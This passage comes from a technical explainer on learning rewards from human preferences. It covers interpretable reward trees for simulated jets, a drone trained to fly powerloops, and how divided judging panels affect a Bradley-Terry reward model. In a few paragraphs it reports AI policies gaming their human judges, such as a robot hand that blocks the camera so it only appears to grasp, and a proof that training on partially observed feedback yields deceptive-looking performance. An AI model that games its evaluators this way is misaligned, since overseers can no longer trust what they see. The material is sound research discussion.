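Engineers can use comparisons between flights to learn a reward, as well as to check one they have already written. Bewley and colleagues used preference labels to learn the whole reward for their three jet tasks, including which of the 30 flight features should count and where any limits should lie. They also wanted people to be able to read the learned reward.

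### Why they chose comparisons

The main reason for using preferences was that pilots have tacit knowledge of good handling. A pilot who can't explain what makes a chase good may still recognise the better of two chases, which is all a preference label requires. An engineer could instead interview pilots and turn their answers into rules, or record them flying each task, but both would take a lot of pilots' time, which is expensive.

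Comparing two flights also requires no rating scale. A pilot who scores flights out of ten has to remember what a 6 meant an hour ago, and that standard may drift during the session. Two pilots would have to agree on what a 6 means before anyone could combine their scores. An engineer can pool comparisons directly, although pilots may still disagree about which flight is better.

In a safety-critical setting, people need to be able to read a reward so that they can check it before a program trains on it and explain to a trainee why a flight scored badly. A weighted sum of the 30 features would be easy to read, but it can't express a rule such as a minimum altitude unless somebody adds a feature for it. A neural network can express almost any rule, but spreads it over many thousands of numbers. Bewley and colleagues chose a decision tree as a compromise between the two.

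### Are comparisons easier than scores?

Bewley and colleagues say that experiments have found that people find it easier to compare options than to score them, and that comparisons vary less than scores. One study they cite for the first claim, *Improving User Specifications for Robot Behavior through Active Preference Learning* (Wilde, Blidaru and colleagues, 2019), did not test whether choosing was easier than rating. In that study, 31 people drew traffic rules for a simulated factory robot, such as one-way roads and areas to avoid, and then chose between pairs of routes up to 20 times. They also rated how acceptable each route was.

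It does show that people may not foresee the effects of rules they write. All but one of the participants accepted at least one alternative to a route that followed their own rules, and they chose the alternative in 44 per cent of the comparisons. With their original rules, the robot's journeys took 1.81 times as long on average as journeys with no rules, and after the comparisons they took 1.55 times as long. The participants' results also became more alike, with the standard deviation falling from 0.43 to 0.22. Part of that convergence comes from the method, because the program began by enforcing every rule strictly and could only relax rules afterwards. The people with the slowest routes therefore had the most room to improve.

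The evidence that comparisons vary less than direct ratings comes from medicine. Guo, Tian and colleagues, in *Experimental Design Under the Bradley-Terry Model*, used 100 images of infants' retinas that five experts had both diagnosed and compared in pairs. They report that the diagnoses varied more than the comparisons, but take that finding from an earlier study of the same images. *Grading Diabetic Retinopathy Using Comparative Assessment*, a pilot study of a different eye disease, tested both methods. Its graders were more consistent when they repeated comparisons than when they repeated direct grades, and they wrongly saw disease in fewer healthy eyes when comparing.

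These results make the claim plausible for pilots, but a doctor can look back and forth between two still images, while a pilot has to watch two flights and remember the first when judging the second. A comparison also yields less information than a grade, because it only puts two images in order instead of placing one on a scale, and 100 retinas make 4,950 possible pairs.

### From labels to a reward tree

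A decision tree is a set of yes-or-no questions, such as "is the distance below 50?". Each answer leads to another question or to a leaf, where the questions stop. In a reward tree, every leaf has a fixed reward. To score one step of a flight, the program follows the answers to a leaf and gives the step that leaf's reward.

The program builds the tree in four stages. It first uses only the judge's preferences between flights, not what happened during them. It finds the returns that make the recorded labels most probable under the Bradley-Terry model, then rescales those returns so that their standard deviation equals the average number of steps in a flight.

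In an invented example with three flights of four steps each, a judge prefers flight 1 to both of the others and flight 2 to flight 3. The estimated returns are 8, 4 and 0, which is 2, 1 and 0 per step.

The program next has to divide these returns among the steps. The labels don't reveal which moments the judge liked, so it spreads each flight's return evenly over its steps. The reward of a leaf is the average of these per-step values over all the steps that fall in it. Suppose the tree has one rule, which sends steps at a distance below 50 to a "near" leaf and the rest to a "far" leaf. Flight 1 has three near steps and one far step, flight 2 has one near and three far, and flight 3 has four far steps. The rewards are then

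near = (3 × 2 + 1 × 1) / 4 = 1.75

far = (1 × 2 + 3 × 1 + 4 × 0) / 8 = 0.625

| Flight | Estimated return | Near steps | Far steps | Return under the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 5.875 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3.625 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2.5 |

The tree puts the flights in the judge's order, so it predicts all three labels correctly. But the far leaf gets some of its reward from the single far step in flight 1, which may have been the worst moment of a good flight. Bewley and colleagues acknowledge that this method looks naive, but found it more robust than several alternatives that were more complex.

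To grow the tree, the program starts with a single leaf, which gives every step the same reward. In the invented case, all three flights then tie, and a tie counts as a wrong prediction. The program next tries every possible cut on every feature and keeps the one that mispredicts the fewest labels. Suppose it also tries a rule on bank angle, and that flight 1 has one steeply banked step, flight 2 has none and flight 3 has three. The banked leaf gets a reward of 0.5 and the level leaf 1.25, so the returns are 4.25, 5 and 2.75. This rule ranks flight 2 above flight 1 and gets one label wrong, so the program chooses the distance rule.

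A set of 200 flights of 20 steps can give about 120,000 possible cuts across the 30 features. The program keeps adding rules until no single cut reduces the number of wrong predictions, or until the tree has 100 leaves. Because it evaluates cuts one at a time, it can miss a pair of rules that would help only in combination.

Finally, the program prunes the tree. It removes rules one at a time, each time removing the one whose loss does the least harm, until a single leaf remains. Of all the trees in this sequence, it keeps the one with the lowest total of wrong predictions plus a penalty of 0.005 per leaf. If wrong predictions are counted as a share of all labels, as Bewley and colleagues report them, an extra leaf must correct more than 5 labels in 1,000 to be kept. The distance rule in the invented example easily meets this threshold because it corrects all three labels.

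### Flying, comparing and refitting

The program that is learning to fly makes one flight, and the judge compares it with about five earlier ones chosen at random. The program adds the new labels to all the old ones, rebuilds the tree from scratch, and uses the new tree as its reward for the next flight. At first the judge compares poor flights, but as the program improves, the judge sees better ones and the labels can capture finer differences. An earlier version extended the old tree instead of rebuilding it, but tended to get stuck with poor early rules.

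To choose an action, the program uses neural networks that predict how the jet will move. It generates 20 possible sequences of commands for the next ten steps, keeps the five with the highest predicted reward and generates 20 more that resemble them. After ten rounds, it carries out the first command of the best sequence, then plans again at the next step. The researchers trained the networks beforehand on random flying, so the program does not have to relearn how the jet moves when the reward changes.

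Computing time matters if the judge is a person. With the planning method, 200 flights took 25 to 60 minutes to compute. Bewley and colleagues (2022) also tried a standard learning method that does not plan, which needed around 50,000 flights and nine hours to do equally well on the Follow task. An expert would have spent most of that time waiting for the next flights to compare.

Judging the flights would still take a pilot nearly seven hours over 200 rounds. This assumes two minutes per round, enough time to watch the new flight and five earlier ones once at normal speed.

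### How well the learned rewards worked

In these experiments, the hand-written formula for each task supplied the preferences instead of a pilot. Each run used 1,000 of these synthetic preferences over 200 flights, and the researchers repeated it ten times for each combination of task and reward model type. For comparison, they trained neural networks on labels collected in the same way.

They measured success by the oracle regret ratio. "Oracle" is their name for the formula that acts as judge, and the ratio is

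(return with the formula − return with the learned reward) / (return with the formula − return of random flying)

Suppose the average return, measured with the formula, is −350 for a program that plans with the formula, −450 for one that plans with a learned reward and −2,350 for random flying. The learned reward falls 100 short of the formula and random flying falls 2,000 short, so the ratio is 100 / 2,000 = 0.05. A ratio of 0 means that the learned reward works as well as the formula, and 1 means that it works no better than random flying.

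Bewley and colleagues also tested an older way of growing trees, which chooses cuts that make the estimated returns within each leaf as similar as possible. The table gives the median of the ten runs, with the best run in brackets.

| Task | Neural network | Reward tree | Reward tree, older method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 0.000 (−0.010) | 0.120 (0.057) | 0.284 (0.158) |
| Chase | −0.030 (−0.051) | 0.040 (−0.011) | 0.126 (0.065) |
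| Land | 0.014 (−0.030) | 0.050 (0.011) | 0.062 (0.010) |

On every task, the typical tree did somewhat worse than the typical neural network, so readability reduced performance. A negative ratio means that the program scored better on the formula when it planned with the learned reward than when it planned with the formula itself. Bewley and colleagues suggest that the learned reward may contain hints useful to a planner that looks only ten steps ahead.

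The trees did worst on Follow, which has the simplest formula. It is a weighted sum in which the penalty rises steadily with distance, and a tree can only approximate that rise in steps. The formulas for Chase and Land contain sudden jumps, which suit a tree better. Bewley and colleagues suspect that the gap between trees and networks narrows as the true reward becomes more irregular, but they tested only three tasks.

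A low ratio doesn't guarantee the right style of flying, because the scale extends down to random flying. In the invented example, a ratio of 0.05 corresponds to 100 points over a flight, or 5 points per step, while the aggressive and gentle chases in the earlier example were only 1 point per step apart. The ratio can also exaggerate a difference. On Follow, the best tree and the best neural network had different scores but produced flights that looked almost identical.

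For Follow and Land, the trees predicted the judge's labels more accurately than the networks did, but the programs that used the trees flew worse. A reward can therefore rank recorded flights well but be less good at guiding a program to new ones. This is encouraging for scoring trainees, which only requires ranking flights.

### Wrong labels and fewer labels

Because people make mistakes, Bewley and colleagues also tested judges that sometimes chose the wrong flight. In all three tasks, about 20 per cent of the labels could be wrong before performance dropped significantly, for both trees and neural networks. Cutting the number of labels to 250 also caused no major drop, and would reduce the earlier estimate of viewing time to about two and a half hours.

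The 20 per cent figure applies to a mild kind of error. The researchers generated wrong answers with the Bradley-Terry model, in which mistakes are random and fall mostly on pairs of flights that are close in quality. Labels for pairs that differ widely therefore stay mostly correct, and these labels matter most for avoiding bad flying. A tired pilot who stopped paying attention would make mistakes on easy pairs too.

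They also tried a judge that gave less weight to the early part of each flight, as a person with a fading memory might. Both kinds of reward model performed well with this judge too.

### Inside the Chase tree

Bewley and colleagues examined the best of the ten Chase trees in detail. It had 17 leaves and used all four features from the judge's formula, mostly in sensible ways. For example, it gave higher rewards when the jet pointed more directly at its target. It also had a rule that gave a low reward below an altitude of 50, exactly where the formula has its cliff.

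The smallest distance in any of the tree's rules was 43.3, above the ideal of 20, so the distance rules treated a jet 5 units behind its target the same as one 20 units behind. The formula would penalize the closer jet 15 points per step. A program trained on this tree therefore gets no direct reward for backing away when the jet is too close, even though being too close is the more dangerous error. Bewley and colleagues think the labels may have included too few comparisons that depended on this difference. They suggest choosing pairs for the judge deliberately instead of at random.

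The tree also used features that were not in the formula, such as closing speed. It penalised a growing gap, which the formula does only indirectly. This may have helped the program fly, but a pilot who read the tree as a description of the judge's standards would learn some standards that the judge did not use.

Because each leaf's reward is an average over known flights, a reader can trace it back to the labels behind it. The low-altitude leaf contained 30 steps from four of the 200 flights. In 49 comparisons between a flight that visited this leaf and one that visited the neighbouring leaf above the limit, the judge always preferred the flight that stayed out of the low-altitude leaf. Another leaf gave a high reward to a jet more than 73 units from its target, based on a single step from one of the ten best flights. An engineer who found this leaf could discount it or ask for more comparisons,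 whereas a neural network could contain the same error but would have no leaf to inspect.

The tree can also be used to explain a score to a trainee. For one flight that broke the altitude limit, Bewley and colleagues turned the active rules into a short text. It describes how the reward rises over the first 16 seconds as the gap closes, then falls sharply when the jet drops below an altitude of 50.

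### What this means for hard limits

The program that used this tree still went below the limit in 8 of 500 flights. That is a poor result for a safety limit, though it would be a good one for a soft preference. The tree was also the best of ten, and the researchers chose it using the judge's formula, which they would not have had with a human judge.

Some of the breaches may come from the planner, which can misjudge where a dive will end. But the way a tree assigns rewards also weakens hard limits. Suppose the formula subtracts 15 points for an ordinary step and 115 for a step below the limit. A flight of 20 steps that dips below it once has a return of −400, or −20 per step. If no other flight visits the low-altitude leaf, that leaf gets a reward of −20 even when the program has estimated the return perfectly. The penalty for a step below the limit is then about 5 points larger than for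 an ordinary step, instead of 100. The leaf's reward falls further if flights stay low for longer. The four flights in the Chase tree's leaf spent seven or eight steps there on average, which on the same assumptions would give a reward of about −52, less than half the formula's penalty.

Labels make the size of a penalty even harder to recover. An error-free judge gives the same answer whether one flight is 5 points better than the other or 500, so a single label can show that breaking the limit is bad but not how bad it is.

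A minimum altitude is also one of the few parts of handling that a pilot can easily put into words. Bewley and colleagues expect practical systems to combine learned rewards with hand-written knowledge, and a fixed limit is an obvious candidate for the hand-written part. An engineer could block any command that would take the jet too low, much as Rothenhäusler and colleagues restricted the actions of their simulated cars. If users find a limit easier to demonstrate than to write down, a program could learn it as an explicit constraint. Deane's *Neurosymbolic learning of constrained behavioural policies through environmental exploration and expert interaction* describes Symplex, a system that derives logical rules of this kind from examples. Engineers could then use the preference labels for questions that pilots find hard to answer in words, such as how much smoothness to give up for a quicker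 turn.

### The judge was a formula

The main weakness of these experiments is that they test only whether a program can recover a known reward, which doesn't show whether it can capture what pilots know. The judge also fit the method's assumptions unusually well. Every quantity in its formulas was among the 30 features, so a perfect answer was possible in principle, and it judged each flight by adding up rewards over the steps, just as a reward tree does.

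Cooper and Harper noticed that a single rating for several tasks tends to reflect the worst of them. If pilots judge a chase in the same way, one violent jolt could decide the comparison however good the other 19 seconds were. A tree that spreads the penalty evenly over the flight would then penalize the jolt too little and the other steps too much.

Reward trees have had some testing with people, though not with pilots. Bewley and Lecue (2022) introduced the method in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, using four simple simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, landing a spacecraft, crossing a maze and driving a small car to a goal. They collected about 600 labels per task, which they equate to an hour of one person's time. With labels from a survey of 62 people, the learned rewards worked well for the pendulum and the spacecraft but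 failed for the maze and the car.

The car's tree shows why. It gave a high reward for reaching the goal, but it also penalised the car for leaving a narrow corridor straight ahead. The car always started facing right, and most of the successful drives in the survey had goals in that direction, so in those drives the car had driven straight ahead. The program wrongly treated driving straight as a reason people liked those drives, an error researchers call causal confusion. The trained car sometimes stayed in the corridor instead of heading for its goal. Bewley and Lecue could find the faulty rules by reading the tree, but only after the training had failed.

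In another test, one person compared new attempts while the program was still learning to land the spacecraft. When the comparisons stopped after 100 attempts, the tree rewarded being near the ground at any speed, and the program learned to crash. Bewley and Lecue then spread the same number of comparisons over more attempts. The new tree penalised fast descents, and the program landed almost as well as one trained on the task's standard reward. The person needed to keep comparing attempts as the program's behaviour changed, because a fault that was rare early on could become common later.

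The trees learned from people contained only rules about the vehicle's state, such as its position or speed, and none about the commands themselves. Bewley and Lecue are wary of generalising from this, but if judges notice only where an aircraft goes, their labels may contain little information about rapid control movements of the kind that overheated the drones' motors.

Bewley and colleagues left a study with pilots to future work. It would need a new measure of success, because calculating the oracle regret ratio requires knowing the true reward. Pilots could instead compare flights made with the learned reward against flights by other pilots.

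### Can people spot what is missing?

A readable reward is useful only if readers can find its faults. Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, tested this with a different kind of tree, whose rules the program adjusts gradually, like the weights of a neural network. One task was to balance a pole on a moving cart while keeping the cart on its track. The labels came from a formula that required both, but in the recorded attempts the pole nearly always fell long before the cart reached the edge of the track.

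The tree had three rules, mostly about the pole's angle, and no clear limit on the cart's position. A program trained on it balanced the pole for all 200 steps from the usual starting point, so watching those runs would not have revealed the fault. When the cart started near the edge of the track, the program met both requirements for only about 8 steps, compared with 172 for a program trained on the true reward. A neural network trained on the same labels had the same fault, but the researchers could see it in the tree before training a program on it.

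The Chase tree has a similar gap, the missing distance of 20. In both cases the researchers knew the true formula, so they knew which rule to look for. A pilot reading a tree learned from another pilot's labels would have to notice that a rule was missing when nobody had written it down. Neither project tested whether people could do this without the formula.

Larger trees are also harder to read. Kalra and Brown found it difficult to work out how a tree with 16 leaves sorted images of handwritten digits, even though it led to good performance. On two Atari video games, where the program has to judge play from the screen, their trees scored well below a neural network. In Breakout, the average score over the middle half of the runs was 29 for the best version of the tree and 49 for the network. In Beam Rider, the scores were 95 and 255. In both games, the best version blended the rewards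 of all its leaves instead of using one, so nobody could trace a reward to a short list of rules. A readable tree is much better suited to a jet described by 30 named features than to a screen of pixels.

*Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) instead builds the reward from named concepts, such as helpfulness and correctness. People label selected responses for each concept and also say which response they prefer. For a jet, the concepts might be responsiveness and smoothness. A pilot could read such a reward more easily than a list of angles and distances, but the people labelling the flights would first have to agree on what counts as smooth.

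## Learning drone acrobatics from one person's preferences

No pilot judged the simulated jets, but people have trained other machines by comparing clips of their behaviour. In the best-known early case, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time. A person picked the better of two clips, each one to two seconds long, 900 times in less than an hour. A reward model learned from these choices while the robot practised. The robot gained about 70 hours of simulated experience in that time, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017).

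The researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand:

R = backward spin × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × drive + 0.05 × backward speed)

Drive is the motor command times the joint's speed, added up over the three joints. The formula has no term for how the robot lands. It produced a backflip, but OpenAI calls the result "a lot less elegant" than the one learned from comparisons. The people who judged it less elegant were on the team that gave the 900 answers, so the learned backflip had been trained to their taste. They also report only one hand-written attempt. Still, the comparison shows the appeal of learning from preferences, which took half the time and didn't require anyone to define what makes a backflip elegant.

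Christiano and colleagues found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, especially for movement. Collecting all the labels early caused problems, as it did in Bewley and Lecue's spacecraft test. A program trained this way to play the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so it kept the same rally going for ever.

### A hand-written reward for the powerloop

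In *Learning Real-World Acrobatic Flight from Human Preferences* (2025), Merk, Geles and colleagues applied the method to a real drone. They trained a 220-gram quadrotor at the University of Zurich to fly powerloops, which are vertical circles that turn the drone upside down at the top. They did all the training in a simulator.

They began with a reward written by hand:

R = 0.5 × speed round the loop − 3 × distance from the loop's plane − roughness

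The formula rewards speed round the loop, which is the part of the drone's velocity that points along a target circle, up to a set maximum. The drone loses points if it drifts sideways out of the loop's plane, the vertical plane that contains the circle. The formula also penalizes roughness, using the rapid part of each command, c, which is what remains after subtracting a smoothed copy. The penalty is 0.008 × (|c| + c²) for each rotation command and 0.0001 × (|c| + c²) for thrust.

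If the units are metres and seconds, drifting 10 centimetres out of the plane lowers the reward by 0.3 points per step, which the drone could offset by flying 0.6 metres per second faster. A rapid wobble of size 1 in one rotation command lowers it by only 0.016 points, equivalent to about 0.03 metres per second, so roughness has little effect on the reward unless it is severe. The formula has no term for the size of the loop and doesn't directly measure roundness or steady speed, though someone watching might care about all three.

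### Five reward models instead of one answer

The standard method in this work is Preference PPO, which uses PPO to train a policy on a reward model fitted with the Bradley-Terry formula. Merk and colleagues changed three parts of it and called the result Reward Ensemble under Confidence (REC).

Five small neural networks each predict a reward for every step. Their average serves as the estimate, and the spread of their predictions (the standard deviation) serves as a measure of doubt. For a whole clip, the program adds up the averages to get a mean return μ, and combines the spreads into σ by adding their squares and taking the square root. The chance that the judge prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is then

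P = Φ((μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²))

where Φ(x) is the chance that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below x. Suppose clip 1 leads by 1 point. If the spreads are 0.6 and 0.8, the square root is 1 and P is about 0.84. If the spreads are three times as large, P falls to about 0.63. The Bradley-Terry formula with β = 1 gives 0.73 in both cases, because it uses only the lead.

Adding squares in this way assumes that errors at different steps are independent, which is doubtful because a network that overrates one moment of a loop will probably overrate the next too. With a spread of 0.05 per step, a clip of 60 steps has a total spread of about 0.4 if the errors are independent and 3 if they all go the same way. The formula may therefore greatly understate the uncertainty. The designers chose the 0.05, and they penalise the networks when their average spread departs from it, partly to stop all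 five from making identical predictions.

The second change rewards uncertainty. During training, the reward for each step is the average of the five networks' predictions plus a random amount that is never negative and averages about 0.8 times the spread of those predictions. This encourages the drone to try movements the networks disagree about, which the judge has often not yet evaluated. The bonus matters for a powerloop because drones in training often get no further than half a flip.

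The last change removes bad predictors. Before each round of retraining, the program tests the five networks on the newest labels and resets the worst one so that it trains from scratch.

### Recovering a known formula

To score the method, Merk and colleagues generated 1,000 synthetic preferences from the hand-written reward, as Bewley and colleagues had done with their jets. They trained each version three times from different random starting points and recorded the best score it reached on the hand-written reward.

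| Training | Average best score | Standard deviation over three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Directly on the hand-written reward | 432.4 | 190.8 |
| Preference PPO | 238.9 | 157.5 |
| With the new preference formula | 281.0 | 187.4 |
| With the new formula and the uncertainty bonus | 153.9 | 174.2 |
| With all three changes (REC) | 382.4 | 80.8 |

REC reached 88.4 per cent of the score from direct training, and Preference PPO reached 55.2 per cent. But scores varied so much between runs that the gap of 143.5 points is only about 1.4 times its standard error and could well be due to chance. The direct-training score of 432.4 is just as uncertain.

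Merk and colleagues write that the new formula and the bonus bring the largest individual gains. This fits the results of their other test, a simulated walking figure, where the average score rose from 719 to 778 with the new formula and to 829 with the bonus, then fell to 815 with resetting. Direct training averaged 931. On the drone, however, adding the bonus cut the average score by almost half, and resetting the worst network then more than doubled it. The walking runs varied much less, so they are better evidence that REC improves on the standard method.

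### The designer against the formula

Merk and colleagues then replaced the formula with the preferences of one person, who compared simulated flights in pairs. The person saw 1,064 pairs and answered "I can't tell" for 64, which left 1,000 labels. Labelling and training together took 4 hours and 43 minutes.

The person who judged the pairs had also designed the hand-written reward, so for every pair, their choice can be compared with the option their own formula would have scored higher.

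| | Designer chose clip 1 | Designer chose clip 2 | Designer called a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula favoured clip 1 | 323 | 167 | 37 |
| Formula favoured clip 2 | 196 | 238 | 39 |

Without the 76 ties, 924 pairs remain. The designer's choice matched the formula's ranking in 323 + 238 = 561 of them, or 60.7 per cent. Chance alone would produce about 465 matches, given how often each rated clip 1 higher, so Cohen's kappa is (561 − 465) / (924 − 465), or about 0.21. With this many pairs, the agreement is certainly better than chance, but it is weak.

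Carelessness is unlikely to explain the low agreement. If the designer had fully shared the formula's standard and sometimes guessed, they would have had to guess on 79 per cent of the pairs to bring agreement down to 60.7 per cent. Someone that unsure would presumably have used the "tie" and "can't tell" buttons more often. The designer did choose clip 1 in 56 per cent of the untied pairs, which is more than chance would normally produce. They may have tended to favour one side of the screen, or the better flights may have appeared there more often.

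The 88.4 per cent is a score on the hand-written formula, which its own designer contradicted in about four comparisons out of ten. The designer could therefore dislike a policy that scores 100 per cent or love one that scores badly. Like the results for the jets, REC's score shows only that the method can recover most of a known standard.

### Is the formula wrong, or is the comparison unfair?

Merk and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the formula. They argue that people judge a manoeuvre as a whole, by its smoothness, timing and visual impression, and that these qualities are hard to express as terms that score one step at a time. The designer knew the task as well as anyone could, so inexperience does not explain the disagreement. The formula also lacks terms for the shape and steadiness of the loop, which supports their view.

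But the learned reward scores one step at a time too. Each network's input is only the drone's current state and its current and previous commands. If timing over a whole loop can't be written as a sum over single steps, these networks can't learn it either. This limit mattered in an experiment in *Preference Transformer* (2023), where a simulated robot had to do two backflips in each jump. The reward had to depend on how many times the robot had already turned. With 300 human comparisons, the robot learned the trick when the reward model could take earlier steps into account, but failed when the model scored each step separately.

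Another possible explanation for the 60.7 per cent is that people don't judge clips by adding up rewards, even when they know the reward exactly. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught people the full reward function of a simple delivery game. Each move loses a point, for instance, and reaching the destination earns 50. The researchers left people who failed a test of the rules out of the results. They had the rest compare short clips and checked how often they preferred the one with the higher total.

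| What the researchers changed | Matches without the change | Matches with it |
|---|---|---|
| Showed each clip's total on screen | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Taught people to judge by the total | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Taught this in one game and tested it in another | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" | 54.8% | 65.2% |

The people in the middle column knew the right reward, but their judgments matched its totals no more often than the Zurich designer's did. A designer could therefore write a perfect reward and still disagree with its totals on four clips out of ten.

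*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) explains how people's preferences can differ from the points total. In one example, a car speeds towards a brick wall, but the clip ends before the crash, so the car loses no points. In another clip, a car that was about to crash steers away and only scrapes the wall, losing a few points. The first clip has the higher score, but most people would probably prefer the second, because they judge how good the driver's decisions were and what situation the clip ends in.

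The paper defines regret as the shortfall from the best possible decisions and tests it on 1,812 comparisons by 50 people. Regret predicted their choices modestly better than the total did, with an average error of 0.57 against 0.62. Random guessing would score 0.69.

With clips of only 1.25 seconds, the same thing could happen to a drone. It might race round the circle for a second while tilting in a way that will soon ruin the loop. The formula would reward the speed, but an experienced designer would see the trouble coming. The effect may be smaller than in the delivery game, because that game ends with a gain or loss of 50 points and a powerloop has no such ending. Asking the designer to judge only what happened inside the clip, as Christiano and colleagues asked their paid judges to do, might reduce the problem.

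Longer clips would show more of how each loop leads into the next, but they take longer to judge. Christiano and colleagues found that the program learned more per comparison from longer clips, but less per frame. Very short clips also wasted time, because people needed a moment to understand what they were seeing. The researchers chose the shortest length above which judging time grew linearly with clip length.

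The choice of pairs may also have lowered the agreement. The program deliberately picked many pairs on which its five networks disagreed, and these were probably closer calls than random pairs would have been. A fifth of the labels came from the first round, before the drone had learned anything from the judge, when neither clip may have looked much like a powerloop. The formula never produces a tie, so it ranks one flight above the other even when both are clumsy and barely differ. The 60.7 per cent figure includes both these pairs and pairs in which one flight was clearly better. If most of the disagreement was on close calls, the formula is a better guide than it seems from that figure.

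The designer also did not judge the same pairs twice, as far as the results show. Without repeats, we can't tell whether the designer has a steady difference in taste or would answer differently on another day. With only one judge, we also can't tell whether anyone else shares that taste.

### What a judge cannot see

A person watching a screen sees only part of what the drone does. OpenAI describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead put its hand between the object and the camera. It seemed to be holding the object from that viewpoint, so the judges approved. The researchers drew thick white lines in the scene to help people judge depth.

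The powerloop could suffer from the same kind of error. If the camera faces the loop, a drone that drifts out of the loop's plane moves towards or away from the viewer, and depth is hard to judge on a flat picture. Yet the hand-written formula gives that drift its largest weight, 3 points per metre. The designer's choices could differ from the formula's rankings on many pairs because the formula uses the drone's exact position, which the designer can't see. In those cases the formula's ranking would be right by the designer's own standard. Showing the designer each flight from two angles would be an easy way to test this.

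Commands are even harder to see. Christiano and colleagues removed the penalties for large motor forces from their robot tasks because a human judge can't see the forces. That made sense in a simulator, but on a real drone, rough commands can overheat the motors. In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, another version of the Zurich paper, Merk, Geles and colleagues warn that judges can assess the shape and smoothness of a path but not rotation rates, thrust commands or energy use. Training on their preferences could therefore produce flights that look impressive but are poorly controlled. They suggest showing judges such measurements next to the video.

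Another remedy would be to apply the command penalty independently of the judge, for example through a direct smoothness penalty on the policy like those used for racing drones. The roughness term in the powerloop formula was meant to protect the hardware, not to make the flight look better. However, roughness probably explains little of the designer's disagreement with the formula, because the term's weights are so small.

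*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves that, under certain conditions, training on the preferences of people who see only part of the scene is bound to go wrong in one of two ways. The policy may make its performance look better than it is, as the robot hand did, or it may go to excessive lengths to make a good impression. In the second case, a drone might waste energy on a showy correction because the judge can see it. If the designers know exactly what the judge can see, they can sometimes still work out the true goal from the judge's answers. In other realistic cases, several goals fit the answers equally well, and more answers of the same kind would not help to choose between them.

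### From the simulator to the air

Merk and colleagues loaded the trained policies onto the real drone without further training. Each policy sets the total thrust and the rates of rotation fifty times a second. The drone can produce thrust of 6.5 times its weight, which is plenty for a loop. All four policies they flew performed continuous powerloops: one trained on the hand-written reward, one trained by Preference PPO on synthetic labels, and two trained by REC, one on synthetic labels and the other on the designer's labels.

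That is a strong result for learning from preferences, since most earlier work stayed in simulation. It is weaker evidence for Merk and colleagues' interpretation that the designer's labels captured something the formula does not fully express, because the policy trained on the formula and the one trained by the weaker method also flew the loops. If the labels added something, it should show in the style of the flight. A test could show people the real flights without telling them which policy was flying, and ask which they prefer. The designer also chose which saved version of the policy trained on human labels to fly, so part of its style may come from that choice instead of from the learned reward.

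The researchers then trained a vertical figure-eight, a manoeuvre of two connected loops for which they had written no reward. Using only a person's comparisons and the same settings as before, REC learned it in the simulator, and the real drone flew it. Adapting the powerloop formula would have meant at least describing a second circle and deciding when the drone should switch between the two, whereas the person comparing attempts only had to recognise the better one. Because no formula was used at any stage, this flight is the clearest evidence in the project that comparisons can replace a hand-written reward.

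It is harder to say how much work preferences save. The powerloop took nearly five hours of labelling and training, and a new manoeuvre needs new labels, whereas OpenAI's researchers wrote their backflip formula in two hours. Merk and colleagues also suggest that the method would let people without expertise teach a drone new skills, but the powerloop's judge was an expert who had designed its reward. Christiano and colleagues offer some support from simpler tasks with simulated robots, where most of the judges were contractors who had never seen the tasks before. Their labels were usually only slightly less effective than labels from the true formula. But those contractors had written instructions on what to prefer, such as moving to the right as fast as possible, and nobody has an instruction that short for a beautiful powerloop.

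## When the experts giving feedback disagree with each other

The drone learned its loops from one person's choices, so they reflect that person's taste. A company building a controller for many users would probably want labels from several pilots. Bewley and colleagues note that comparisons are easy to pool, but the pilots may still disagree about what good flying is. A reward model gives each flight a single score, so fitting the model resolves those disagreements by some rule, which usually nobody has chosen.

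### What a reward model learns from a divided panel

Suppose a panel of pilots compares three recorded chases, one brisk, one moderate and one gentle. From best to worst, 55 per cent of the pilots rank them brisk, moderate, gentle. The other 45 per cent find the brisk chase too rough and rank them moderate, gentle, brisk. An engineer asks about every pair equally often and pools the answers.

| Chase | Share preferring it to brisk | To moderate | To gentle | Expected wins out of 2 |
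|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brisk | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 |
| Moderate | 0.45 | – | 1.00 | 1.45 |
| Gentle | 0.45 | 0 | – | 0.45 |

With β = 1, the Bradley-Terry fit gives moderate a score of about 1.52, brisk 0.99 and gentle 0. A program that picks the highest-scoring chase would therefore fly the moderate one, although a majority of the panel prefers the brisk chase to both of the others. The model also predicts that pilots will choose moderate over brisk 63 per cent of the time, but they do so only 45 per cent of the time.

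This happens because the best fit makes each chase's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. If the moderate chase won more often than the model predicted, raising its score would make the labels more probable, so the fit could still improve. When every pair comes up equally often, a chase with a higher score also has more predicted wins, so the scores rank the chases by total wins, whatever the result of any single pairing.

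The Borda count is a voting rule that ranks options by how often they beat the others. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that ordinary preference learning follows this rule whenever the labels depend on information the reward model does not receive, which they call hidden context. The proof assumes unlimited labels, pairs drawn evenly at random and a reward model flexible enough to give any option any score.

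Hidden context includes the judge's identity, and *Distributional Preference Learning* also counts passing lapses of judgement and the objective the judge had in mind. The type of display can also affect a judge's answers. In *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback* (2025), people judged the same pairs of robot paths in virtual reality and on flat screens. When their answers differed, they had preferred shorter, straighter paths on the flat screen. So a single pilot who labels some flights in a simulator and others on a laptop may give answers as mixed as a small panel's.

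### Is the compromise a fault?

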